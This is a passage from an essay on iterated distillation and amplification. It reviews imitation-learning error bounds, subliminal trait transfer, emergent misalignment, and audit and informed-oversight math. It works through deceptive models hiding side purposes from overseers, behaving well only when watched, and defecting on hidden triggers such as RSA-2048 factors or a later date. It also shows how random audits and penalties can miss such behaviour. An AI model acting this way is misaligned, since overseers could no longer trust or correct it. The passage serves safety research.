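Imitating someone well can also take more ability than outperforming them. Yudkowsky's example is Shusaku, a famous Go player of the past. Building a program whose games a scholar can't distinguish from Shusaku's is harder than building one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a model that imitates people nearly perfectly is probably more capable than they are, and therefore capable enough to hide things from them. Christiano agreed and took this as a reason not to rely on perfect imitation.

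### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls the underlying problem "X-and-only-X". Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily run the program on many scrambled cubes, count the moves and train on the score. But the score wouldn't change if the program also varied the computer's memory activity to send out mobile phone signals. The developer can test whether the program does X, but has no comparable test for whether it also does some subtle Y that nobody thought to look for.

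The same thing can happen with an assistant's work. H can check that a proposed timetable fits in every meeting and avoids clashes. It is much harder to check whether the assistant also chose the timetable to keep the client away from the one colleague who audits the assistant's work.

An exact imitation of H would avoid the problem, because its timetables would have all the properties of H's timetables and no others. With an inexact imitation the problem returns, and its severity depends on how the imitation differs from H. An assistant that is only a slower H produces worse timetables but adds no secret purpose to them. If the only guarantee is that a human judge can't tell the assistant from H, its timetables may serve any purpose that the judge would miss.

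Christiano replied that perfect imitation would solve the problem but isn't plausible, and that his approach doesn't depend on it. He also said that Yudkowsky's description conflates what training selects for with what the trained model optimises for. Training for X selects only for X, but it may well produce a model that is itself optimising for Y, and whose actions then serve both. This is the learned aim in the last kind of error above. Christiano proposed to deal with it in two steps. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer with insight into how the model reached its decision should be able to notice when it chose an action for the sake of a bad side effect. The second is to use other techniques to find the situations in which the model would behave badly, or to give good reason to think that there are none.

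Christiano doesn't claim to have solved informed oversight or reliability. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He wants distillation to produce a model that may "mess up all over the place" but never directs its intelligence at a bad end. The plan can therefore survive a large loss of skill during imitation, but the two extra techniques have to catch any pursuit of bad ends that imitation lets through.

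### Errors over a long task

An assistant that organises a conference takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. If it books a hotel for the wrong week, it then has to reply to speakers who can't come. H didn't make that mistake, so H's demonstrations never covered this situation, and the assistant is now more likely to make another mistake.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can compound in this way. Let T be the number of steps within one task (not the number of IDA rounds), and let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

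With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an average of εT² = 10 wrong steps per task, 100 times the simple estimate of εT = 0.1. This can happen if all the error measured by ε falls on the first step. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of an error there. If the learner never recovers from that error, all 100 steps are wrong, so the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10 wrong steps per task.

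Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

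The learner now has examples of what to do after its own mistakes. If ε is its error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. DAgger's guarantee adds to this bound a constant that doesn't grow with T.

The table shows the extra mistakes for ε = 0.001. The middle column uses Kääriäinen's example, which Ross and colleagues cite. In it, a learner predicts a sequence, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. The learner makes T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes on average. The formula matches a sequence of two symbols in which one error flips every later prediction until another error flips them back.

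| Steps, T | Expert labels the learner's own situations (εT, with u = 1) | Kääriäinen's example, demonstrations only | Highest possible, demonstrations only (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

The left-hand figures assume that mistakes are recoverable. If the assistant leaves a guest off an invitation, H can fix it with another email, and u is close to 1. But H can't undo an email that sends the client's salary list to the whole company. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. The figures also assume that the learner does as well in the situations its own actions lead to as it did on the demonstrations. Both columns use ε = 0.001 for simplicity, but situations that follow a mistake may be harder. The guarantee for DAgger also requires about uT rounds of retraining, a well-behaved loss function,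 and an expert who can say what to do in any situation the learner's mistakes lead to, and in IDA that expert is a slow and expensive team.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, criticise the further assumption that the task can be restarted, which underlies all the formal results they review. Their counterexample is a sales representative who emails clients, because a relationship with a real client can't be reset, and H's assistant can't restart its task either.

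Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when its hypotheses about the demonstrator's behavior disagree. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis it still considers plausible, and it takes the action with that probability. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the demonstrator decide with the remaining probability. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is a limit on how likely it becomes with the imitator. They also prove that the requests for help become rarer.

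In a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations look wrong, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The method formalizes one part of corrigibility, asking when unsure, and directly addresses inputs unlike the training data. The guarantee holds only if the demonstrator's true behaviour is among the hypotheses, and the full method would need far too much computation to imitate anything as complicated as a person.

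Later work is somewhat more encouraging about plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the learner uses one network for all steps and can represent the expert exactly. They show that, for a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T. Their analysis controls how far the whole sequence of actions departs from the expert's, rather than the average error per step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall as a share of total reward didn't get worse as the task got longer.

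But IDA probably doesn't satisfy the condition that the learner can represent the expert exactly, because A[1] has to stand in for a whole team while using a fraction of the computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors compound again when this condition fails, and mentions distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where it may fail. Training that minimizes the sum of per-step losses can select a model whose quality declines as sequences get longer, even if another available model would be a good copy. The paper proves that every objective of this type has this weakness, including those in which the expert labels situations the learner itself reaches. A method that avoids it exists in theory but is impractical to compute.

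For language models, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth as a worst case when a student learns only from text its teacher wrote. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the counterpart of DAgger, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the targets. However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) finds that teacher-written text can sometimes work as well.

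The bounds count disagreements with the expert, so they apply to random lapses and lost fine points to the extent that these show up as disagreements. Labelling the situations that the learner itself causes also brings in some unfamiliar inputs, but not a new kind of fraudulent invitation. It also may not help with an assistant that has learned to give H nothing to object to. Such an assistant acts as H would while H is labelling its actions, so ε can be zero, which makes both bounds zero.

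### Copying the team or earning its approval

A model trained to imitate the overseer, H, picks up H's flaws, but a model trained on H's reward can learn to exploit them. Suppose H softens bad news in 5% of reports to the client and would regret this on reflection. A model that imitates H well will soften bad news in about 5% of its own reports. But if H grades softened reports slightly higher, a model that maximises its grade will soften bad news in all of them.

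Reward works better than imitation for some kinds of error. The team can grade an invented confirmation far below a clumsy greeting, whereas simple imitation may treat them as equally large departures. The model also doesn't have to reproduce the team's exact wording, the kind of mimicry that Yudkowsky thinks is so demanding. A commenter under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* observed that when a model learns by imitation, the "overseer" is a passive template that doesn't really oversee anything. In distillation by reward, the team at least looks at what the model does. This helps with lapses and lost fine points if the team notices them, but not with a model whose real aim is a high grade.

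Developers often combine the two methods. They first train a model to imitate, then train it further by reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues show why this safeguard can fail. Suppose that in some situation the team would never invent a confirmation, while the imitator does so with probability 0.001, and that inventing one earns a high grade. The penalty for moving from 0.001 to doing it every time is

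log(1 / 0.001) ≈ 6.9,

which a large enough reward outweighs. If the developer could measure the distance from the team itself, the penalty would be infinite. So an imitation error that showed up only as a rare lapse can become a habit once reward training finds it useful.

Their main theorem extends this to situations that have never occurred. An ideal Bayesian imitator can't be sure what the demonstrator would do there, so it assigns some probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take. After a simple unprecedented event, a reward-seeking model can therefore earn close to the maximum reward at a small total penalty, however safe the demonstrator was. More training data increases the penalty only extremely slowly.

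The proof concerns an idealised learner that no computer can run, but Cohen and colleagues also used reward to train a real language model, with a penalty for departing from an imitator, the open model Mixtral. The trained model exploited the fact that the imitator still gives simple behaviours some probability, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. Limiting the total variation distance instead, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event, would be worse even if the imitation were perfect. With a limit of 0.01, a model could spend 1% of the time doing whatever earned the most reward and behave normally otherwise.

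They propose instead penalizing the model for departing from the imitator that asks for help. That imitator itself gives an action some probability only if the demonstrator might take it under every serious hypothesis, so reward training has much less to exploit. Nobody has tested this yet, because doing so would first require a practical approximation of the imitator.

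## What experiments show about training one model on another's outputs

Developers routinely train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Each run is a single distillation step, and researchers can measure what the student picks up or loses in it. These experiments test distillation without amplification, because the teacher is nearly always one model, sometimes with an extra instruction, rather than a person working with many copies of a model. Most of the experiments use small open models.

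### Traits that pass through harmless data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's preferences from data that have nothing to do with them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

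1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal and think about it all the time. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
3. Throw out every answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a student on those answers. It starts as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.
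5. Train a control student on numbers from the model without the instruction, and ask both students for their favourite animal.

The strict filter in the original number experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but the model trained on the remaining data still acquired the preferences. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way, and that traits could spread through code and written-out reasoning as well as through numbers.

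The effect can be very large, but it is erratic. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, the control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. But numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the same model less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

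Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's number lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In IDA, H could read every line of the training data, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a trait of the current model to the next one.

Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a simplified version with squared error gives the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L be a loss that falls as a model comes to prefer owls. The teacher takes one small training step, δ = −α∇L(θ₀). On any given input, this changes its output by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. The student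 also starts at θ₀ and takes one small step towards the teacher's output on that input. Its step is about ηJᵀJδ, which changes L by about

∇L · ηJᵀJδ = −(η/α)‖Jδ‖².

Here α and η are positive step sizes, so the change is never positive. The student moves towards preferring owls or stays where it was. The argument doesn't depend on the input's content, so the input can be a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

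The theorem covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies many steps in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, and finds that the student still acquires the teacher's trait.

IDA would probably meet the shared-start condition, since in the 2018 experiments one network both helped H and learned from the team's answers. But H's words and choices don't come from that network's weights, and mixing them into the data might weaken the effect. The number experiments included no human contributions, so they can't show how much.

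The number version also seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a lightweight training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with the model's usual prompt.

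If developers distil by adjusting all the weights, this kind of transfer may not be a practical problem for IDA. But the wolf result also shows that tests can miss a transferred trait, because an overseer who tested that student under its usual prompt would have concluded that the interest in wolves had not transferred.

Ordinary prose can also transmit traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text strongly picked up two of five animal preferences, despite aggressive filtering. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a broad enough range.

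### Correct answers from a teacher with bad priorities

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday distillation. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of its task and one to avoid it. They then tested both on different scenarios, in which an AI agent must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harmful option 51% of the time, the harm-accepting version 25%, and the harm-avoiding version 56%.

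Both versions then answered science and general reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. The students were therefore trained only on correct answers to harmless questions, and they got better at such questions. But students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm much more often than students of the harm-accepting one. The rates were 59% against 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 52% against 28% for Granite-4.1-8B, which comes from a different developer. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and depended on the student.

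Much of the difference between the students came from a small share of the tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same beginning of an answer and recorded where they would continue differently. The teachers differed at about 2% of the tokens, which were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens didn't reduce the gap.

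So H could mark every answer correct and still train the next model to care less about people's safety. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests wouldn't reliably reveal this either, because the students didn't differ consistently on them. Finding the crucial words required comparing the teacher with a second one that had a different disposition. In IDA, the team would need a similar point of comparison, such as an earlier model it had good reason to trust.

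Tang and Yen also tried to repair the students of the harm-accepting teacher. Training them to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones made them avoid harm more often, but still less often than students of the original model given the same training. Training them on safe answers alone made them worse.

Tang and Yen deliberately gave the teacher its disposition, so their result shows how distillation can spread an error but not how the error begins. If A[1] had such a disposition, it could pass it to A[2] in the same way through its contributions to the team's answers, although H would also choose among those contributions and write part of the text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that such a disposition mostly persists or fades over further rounds rather than growing.

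### Safety before and after distillation

A student can also lose good behaviour that it had before distillation. Detecting this requires comparing the teacher with the student before and after distillation. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, as the teacher and Llama 3.3-70B as the original student. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests.

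| Test | Student before distillation | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Conversations without a phishing attempt | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student became less safe on every test. On two of them it ended up less safe than its teacher, so it didn't just acquire its teacher's standards. Its phishing attempts also became more skilful, scoring 1.96 out of 5 for social engineering, compared with 1.61 before distillation and 2.89 for the teacher. In IDA terms, distillation made the student more capable but less aligned, and the added capability made the loss of alignment more harmful.

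The results are less uniform across all the models distilled from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary models of the same sizes and families. On multiple-choice questions about risky content, four of the six scored lower than their counterparts, by 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points, and two scored higher. But when the models had to respond to risky requests, four of the six gave harmful answers less often than their counterparts. The largest distilled model was worse than its counterpart at recognising risky content (82.6% against 87.4%) but gave harmful answers less often (3.5% against 6.9%). Recognising a risk is mostly a matter of skill, so a developer who relied on the multiple-choice questions would have misjudged how this model behaved.

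*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found both improvements and regressions. In one privacy test, models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked information in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models. But in a test of moral judgement, the distilled models refused 32% of harmless requests, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-trained models.

Almost any further training can weaken a model's safety training, so the teacher may not be the cause of these losses. Zhou and colleagues themselves suspect that fine-tuning eroded the safety training of Llama 3.3. Separating the two explanations requires a control model trained on the same questions, with answers from a source other than the teacher.

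*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) includes such a control. In the test, a model must say which of two people fits a description but isn't given enough information to decide, so the fair answer is "unknown". Before Rath's training, Gemma-2-2B gave that answer 77% of the time. Rath then trained copies of it on 51,760 everyday prompts, with answers from either a larger Gemma model or the public Alpaca dataset.

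After distillation, the model named one of the two people in 10% to 15% of the cases where it had originally declined to choose, depending on the random seed. In the control, which was trained on Alpaca answers, it did so in 6% to 10%. The rate of answers that matched a stereotype was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher after distillation than in the control at every seed. So a large part of the loss came from further training of any kind, and the teacher's answers added a few points. Rath describes the Alpaca answers as human-written, but Stanford researchers generated the original dataset with an OpenAI model. The control may therefore be a kind of distillation too, and the difference may reflect which teacher was used more than whether there was one.

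Rath also measured how much a model's answers change when the same test is run again. In one untrained model, OLMo-2-1B, 27% of refusals became stereotyped answers on the second run. These are the random lapses described in the previous section, and researchers who compare a model before and after distillation only once can easily mistake them for lasting damage.

Rath tried the obvious remedy, adding examples of good refusals to the training data, on another model, SmolLM2-1.7B. When school science questions came with an added option of "cannot be determined", which was never correct, versions trained on simple refusals chose it 63% to 95% of the time, compared with 14% for the original model. They had learned to choose the option often, even when a question had an answer. An overseer who measured only how often they declined the unanswerable questions would have concluded that the remedy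 worked.

The success of other attempts to distil safe behaviour depended heavily on which examples the developers used. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training on a teacher's refusals made three students easier to trick into harmful answers. Restricting the data to simple refusals reversed this for two of them and reduced the damage for the third. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), by contrast, training one R1-distilled model on outputs from a model of another family raised its safety by 25.3%, though it lost some reasoning ability.

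A safe final answer can also come with unsafe reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. Some of the reasoning in the data did not identify a request as harmful, was unclear about whether to help, or included dangerous details. A reader can see these faults, unlike the traits transmitted through numbers in subliminal learning. A team that reads the reasoning as well as the answer could therefore remove them before distillation, and H's many helpers are well suited to that job.

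### When a narrow flaw spreads

In the previous section's budget example, the assistant differs from H only in cancelling the payment to the client's brother. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a flaw in one kind of training data can change a model's behaviour far more widely.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and disturbing answers to general questions. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational. This suggests that the models learned from the apparent purpose of the answers as well as from the code.

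Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how such misalignment spreads across subjects and tasks. They built 12 sets of bad answers, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained on one set misbehaved to a fairly similar degree on all the subjects, but more on the task it had trained on than on the others. In the IDA example, an assistant that learned to give bad budgeting advice might therefore be more likely to give bad medical advice than to write a misleading summary of the budget. An overseer who checks for side effects should therefore test the same task in other subjects, including dissimilar ones.

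The misalignment was also surprisingly easy to reverse. Further training on good answers from a single set usually brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the problem. This is encouraging for IDA because the next round might repair a broad fault without finding every instance of it. But the rate was measured by having another AI model grade visible answers to test questions, so a student that had learned to behave well only when someone was checking could get the same score.

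These experiments also start with much worse data than a careful team would produce. Their training sets consist of bad answers, whereas the brother's payment affected one budget line in 20,000. The experiments show that a model can generalise from a narrow fault to a broad one, but they don't show that a rare slip by H would have this effect.

### When the teacher grades the student's own text

In the experiments so far, the student mostly learned from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the language-model counterpart of DAgger, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each step.

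A common version of on-policy distillation reduces KL(student‖teacher) over the student's own text. KL in this direction is infinite when a model sometimes does something its team would never do, so in principle this training should penalise a student heavily for forwarding the client's bank details even once in a thousand times. But developers often reduce computation by comparing only the few tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, and an action that rare may not be among them.

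Most research on on-policy distillation has measured the transfer of skill, but in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the transfer of safety. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safe behaviour throughout its original training, and the students were copies of a standard model of the same size. After distillation and ordinary safety training, they trained every model further on harmless school mathematics, which often weakens safety. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the average accuracy on general tests.

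| Model | Harmful requests, before mathematics | After mathematics | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with ordinary safety training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Student, with distillation on the teacher's text | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Student, with on-policy distillation | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Right after distillation, the two students look almost equally safe, and the difference appears only when they train on something else. This matters for IDA because a model that has just passed its safety tests may then be trained further. Shang and colleagues attribute the on-policy student's advantage to the teacher correcting the student's own mistakes. But the two methods also used opposite directions of KL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote the text. When at least a fifth of the later training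 data was harmful, the on-policy student did no better than the one with ordinary safety training.

A distillation method that copies a teacher more faithfully can also pass on more of a bad teacher's misalignment. Askin and colleagues trained students on harmless prompts with a deliberately misaligned teacher, using three methods. In the first, the student learned only from the teacher's text. In the second, it also matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and received only the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it had written. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than training on text alone, and about as much as matching the full probabilities. With a fixed teacher, changing the training data changed how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher determined which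 tasks and subjects it affected most.

Tang and Yen got a similar result with their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. Students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, and the teachers only scored them. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training on the harm-accepting teacher's scores and in 35.8% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. No text from either teacher reached the students, so an overseer who read everything they trained on would have found only the students' own writing.

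A teacher's output probabilities can carry a trait even when the text doesn't mention it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tracked a preference for bears through on-policy distillation into a very small model. When Askin and colleagues excluded the probabilities of animal words from training, the transfer dropped sharply but didn't disappear. They conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment and not just the content of the data.

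However, on-policy distillation doesn't copy everything. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a version of a model that researchers had pushed into refusing nearly every request, including harmless ones. The student became safer but didn't start refusing harmless requests. A teacher with an obvious fault can therefore still be useful if training draws on only part of its behaviour. But someone has to know about the fault to choose that part, so the team in IDA couldn't do this for a hidden error.

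A few experiments use a teacher that somewhat resembles an amplified model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives extra information about safety. The student writes answers without this information, and the teacher corrects them token by token. The researchers measured how often each kind of extra information turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones. The more often it did so, the less harmful the student became after distillation, without refusing more harmless requests. This is a small version of amplifying a model and then distilling the result, and it made the model safer, but it didn't involve consulting several copies or splitting up the task. Shang and colleagues also point out that the student can become only as safe as the same model with the extra information.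 If that information doesn't reveal an error, the student has no better behaviour to copy.

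## How an amplified overseer can find and correct errors

IDA relies on the next round to catch what distillation lost. Suppose that A[1] drafts a note telling the client that all six dinner guests have confirmed, although one of them never replied. The repair should go like this:

1. H splits the check into small questions. Who are the guests? What did each of them write? Does the note match their replies?
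2. Copies of the model answer these questions, and H looks up some of the answers directly, for instance by opening the mailbox.
3. One copy finds no reply from the sixth guest. H asks where the claim in the note came from, and the copies find no source for it.
4. In distillation by imitation, H writes a better note, which says that five guests have confirmed. In distillation by reward, H gives the note a low grade.
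5. The next model, A[2], learns from the better note or the low grade.

Finding the error doesn't guarantee that A[2] will avoid it. A[2] learns from thousands of examples, so correcting one note may not change how it handles the next dinner. KataGo learned to counter each version of the ring attack without learning the general idea, and A[2] might similarly learn to be careful about dinners but not about meetings. So H also has to work out how general the fault is and collect enough examples to cover it.

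### Why the overseer should be the stronger party

If amplification adds more capability than distillation loses, A[2] will be more capable than any single copy on the team but less capable than the whole team. The hope is that the team could then understand every part of any plan A[2] might make, including a plan to mislead the team.

Hubinger gives two reasons why this may not work. First, a model can become stronger than the team it imitates if it finds a much more compact way to do the team's work, and IDA needs some such compression to be practical to run. Second, even a stronger overseer may fail, because hiding deception could be easier than finding it. The overseer's chance of finding deception probably depends on its transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity.

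### Informed oversight

A model also has information about its own work that a more capable team may lack. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, states the problem formally. A weak agent A takes an action y, and a strong agent B, who cares about the action's true value U(y), gives A a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict where the two will differ, then A does best by maximising U. But B(y) may not meet this condition even if B is smarter than A.

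Christiano's example is an agent that has to write an original essay using a large library. The overseer has time to look at only a few of the books. If the agent copies its essay from a book in the library, the agent knows which one, but being intelligent doesn't help the overseer work out which book to open.

One remedy, which Christiano raised as a possibility, is to reward the agent with the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a copied essay gets 8 points if the overseer doesn't discover the copying and 2 if the agent admits it. With a bonus of 3 for a full explanation, the agent gets 8 for keeping quiet and 5 for confessing, so the bonus would have to exceed 6 for the agent to score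 higher by confessing.

The team can also cross-examine the model. A false explanation of one step has to be consistent with the model's answers about every other step, and H's many copies can ask far more questions than H could alone, so honesty may be the easiest policy for the model. But cross-examination doesn't ensure that the model's explanations describe the computation that produced its answers.

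A more direct approach is to look inside the model. The team needs to find out what information the model has, but doesn't need to understand everything the model does. In the essay example, it would be enough to discover that the text came from a particular book, without knowing how the agent chose each word.

Distillation by imitation needs informed oversight too. The team understands the answers it writes, but it can tell whether the model gives those answers for a different reason only if it has some insight into how the model works.

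### Random audits

Checking everything this thoroughly would cost too much, so the team would audit a random sample of the model's acts. Let a be the share of acts it audits and d the chance that an audit of a bad act detects the problem. The chance of catching at least one of k bad acts is then

1 − (1 − ad)ᵏ.

If the team audits 1% of acts and detects 90% of the bad acts it audits, it catches any given bad act with probability 0.009. The chance of catching at least one of 100 bad acts is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. The chance reaches 95% at 332 bad acts.

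| Acts audited | Detection per audit | Chance of catching at least one of 100 bad acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 63% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A team whose audits detect 1% of errors has to audit every act to do about as well as a team that audits 1% of acts and detects 90% of the errors in them. Auditing more acts doesn't help with hidden errors, because the audits can't detect them.

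The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of success. But "90% detection" could mean a 90% chance that the team can recognise this type of bad act at all. If it can't, every audit will miss the act, so the chance of ever catching the model can't exceed 90%, however many audits the team runs.

Even after a clean audit record, the chance of future errors can be substantial. Suppose H initially considers every error rate equally likely, and n perfectly accurate audits find no bad acts. If the model's future acts are like the audited ones, the chance of at least one bad act among the next m is m/(m + n + 1). After 10,000 clean audits, this chance is about 9% for the next 1,000 acts and 50% for the next 10,000.

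In distillation by reward, audits can also deter bad acts. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Suppose a bad act earns g if nobody notices it and costs the model P if the team catches it, which happens with probability q. The act doesn't pay if

P > g(1 − q)/q.

The penalty has to be more than 110 times the gain for q = 0.009 and more than 9,999 times the gain for q = 0.0001. For q = 0, no penalty is large enough. The model also has to anticipate the penalty correctly. If it learned only from experience, with q = 0.009 it would typically commit about 100 bad acts before the first penalty.

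Large penalties have side effects if the model isn't sure what counts as forbidden. In Saunders's example, an agent can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. It is more likely to repeat an existing book by accident if it writes about Shakespeare, so it chooses the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions in which any faults would be hard to detect. Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty using the estimated probability of detection, but this would only partly solve the problem.

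An audit after the fact cannot undo an irreversible act. If an assistant emails the client's salary list to the whole company, the team has a 0.9% chance of noticing, and by then everyone has the list. In the high-stakes settings that Ziegler and colleagues describe, the team has to check an act before it takes effect. Even if the team checks every such act, detecting 90% of the bad ones still lets one in ten through. It is therefore safer to find out whether the model is disposed to act badly before giving it the opportunity.

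### Searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour

Ziegler and colleagues propose adversarial training for high-stakes settings, in which examples that make the model fail are generated and the model is then trained on them. In IDA, the team could invent strange calendar invitations, find one that gets the assistant to forward bank details, and train it not to.

This method can fix only the failures that somebody finds. In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the tenth takes about 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. Deployment will expose the model to many situations more complex than anything in its training, so users may run into a failure that the developer could not have found.

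The team can't even write down the inputs that would trigger some failures. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. The team can't put those factors in a training example, though somebody may publish them one day. A model could similarly use the date and behave badly only from 2030.

Christiano's solution is to relax the task, so that the team only has to describe a situation, such as "an email that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The team then has to judge what the model would do in that situation, which requires a good understanding of the model's internals. In a version of this idea, the model's penalty depends on the worst situation the team can describe:

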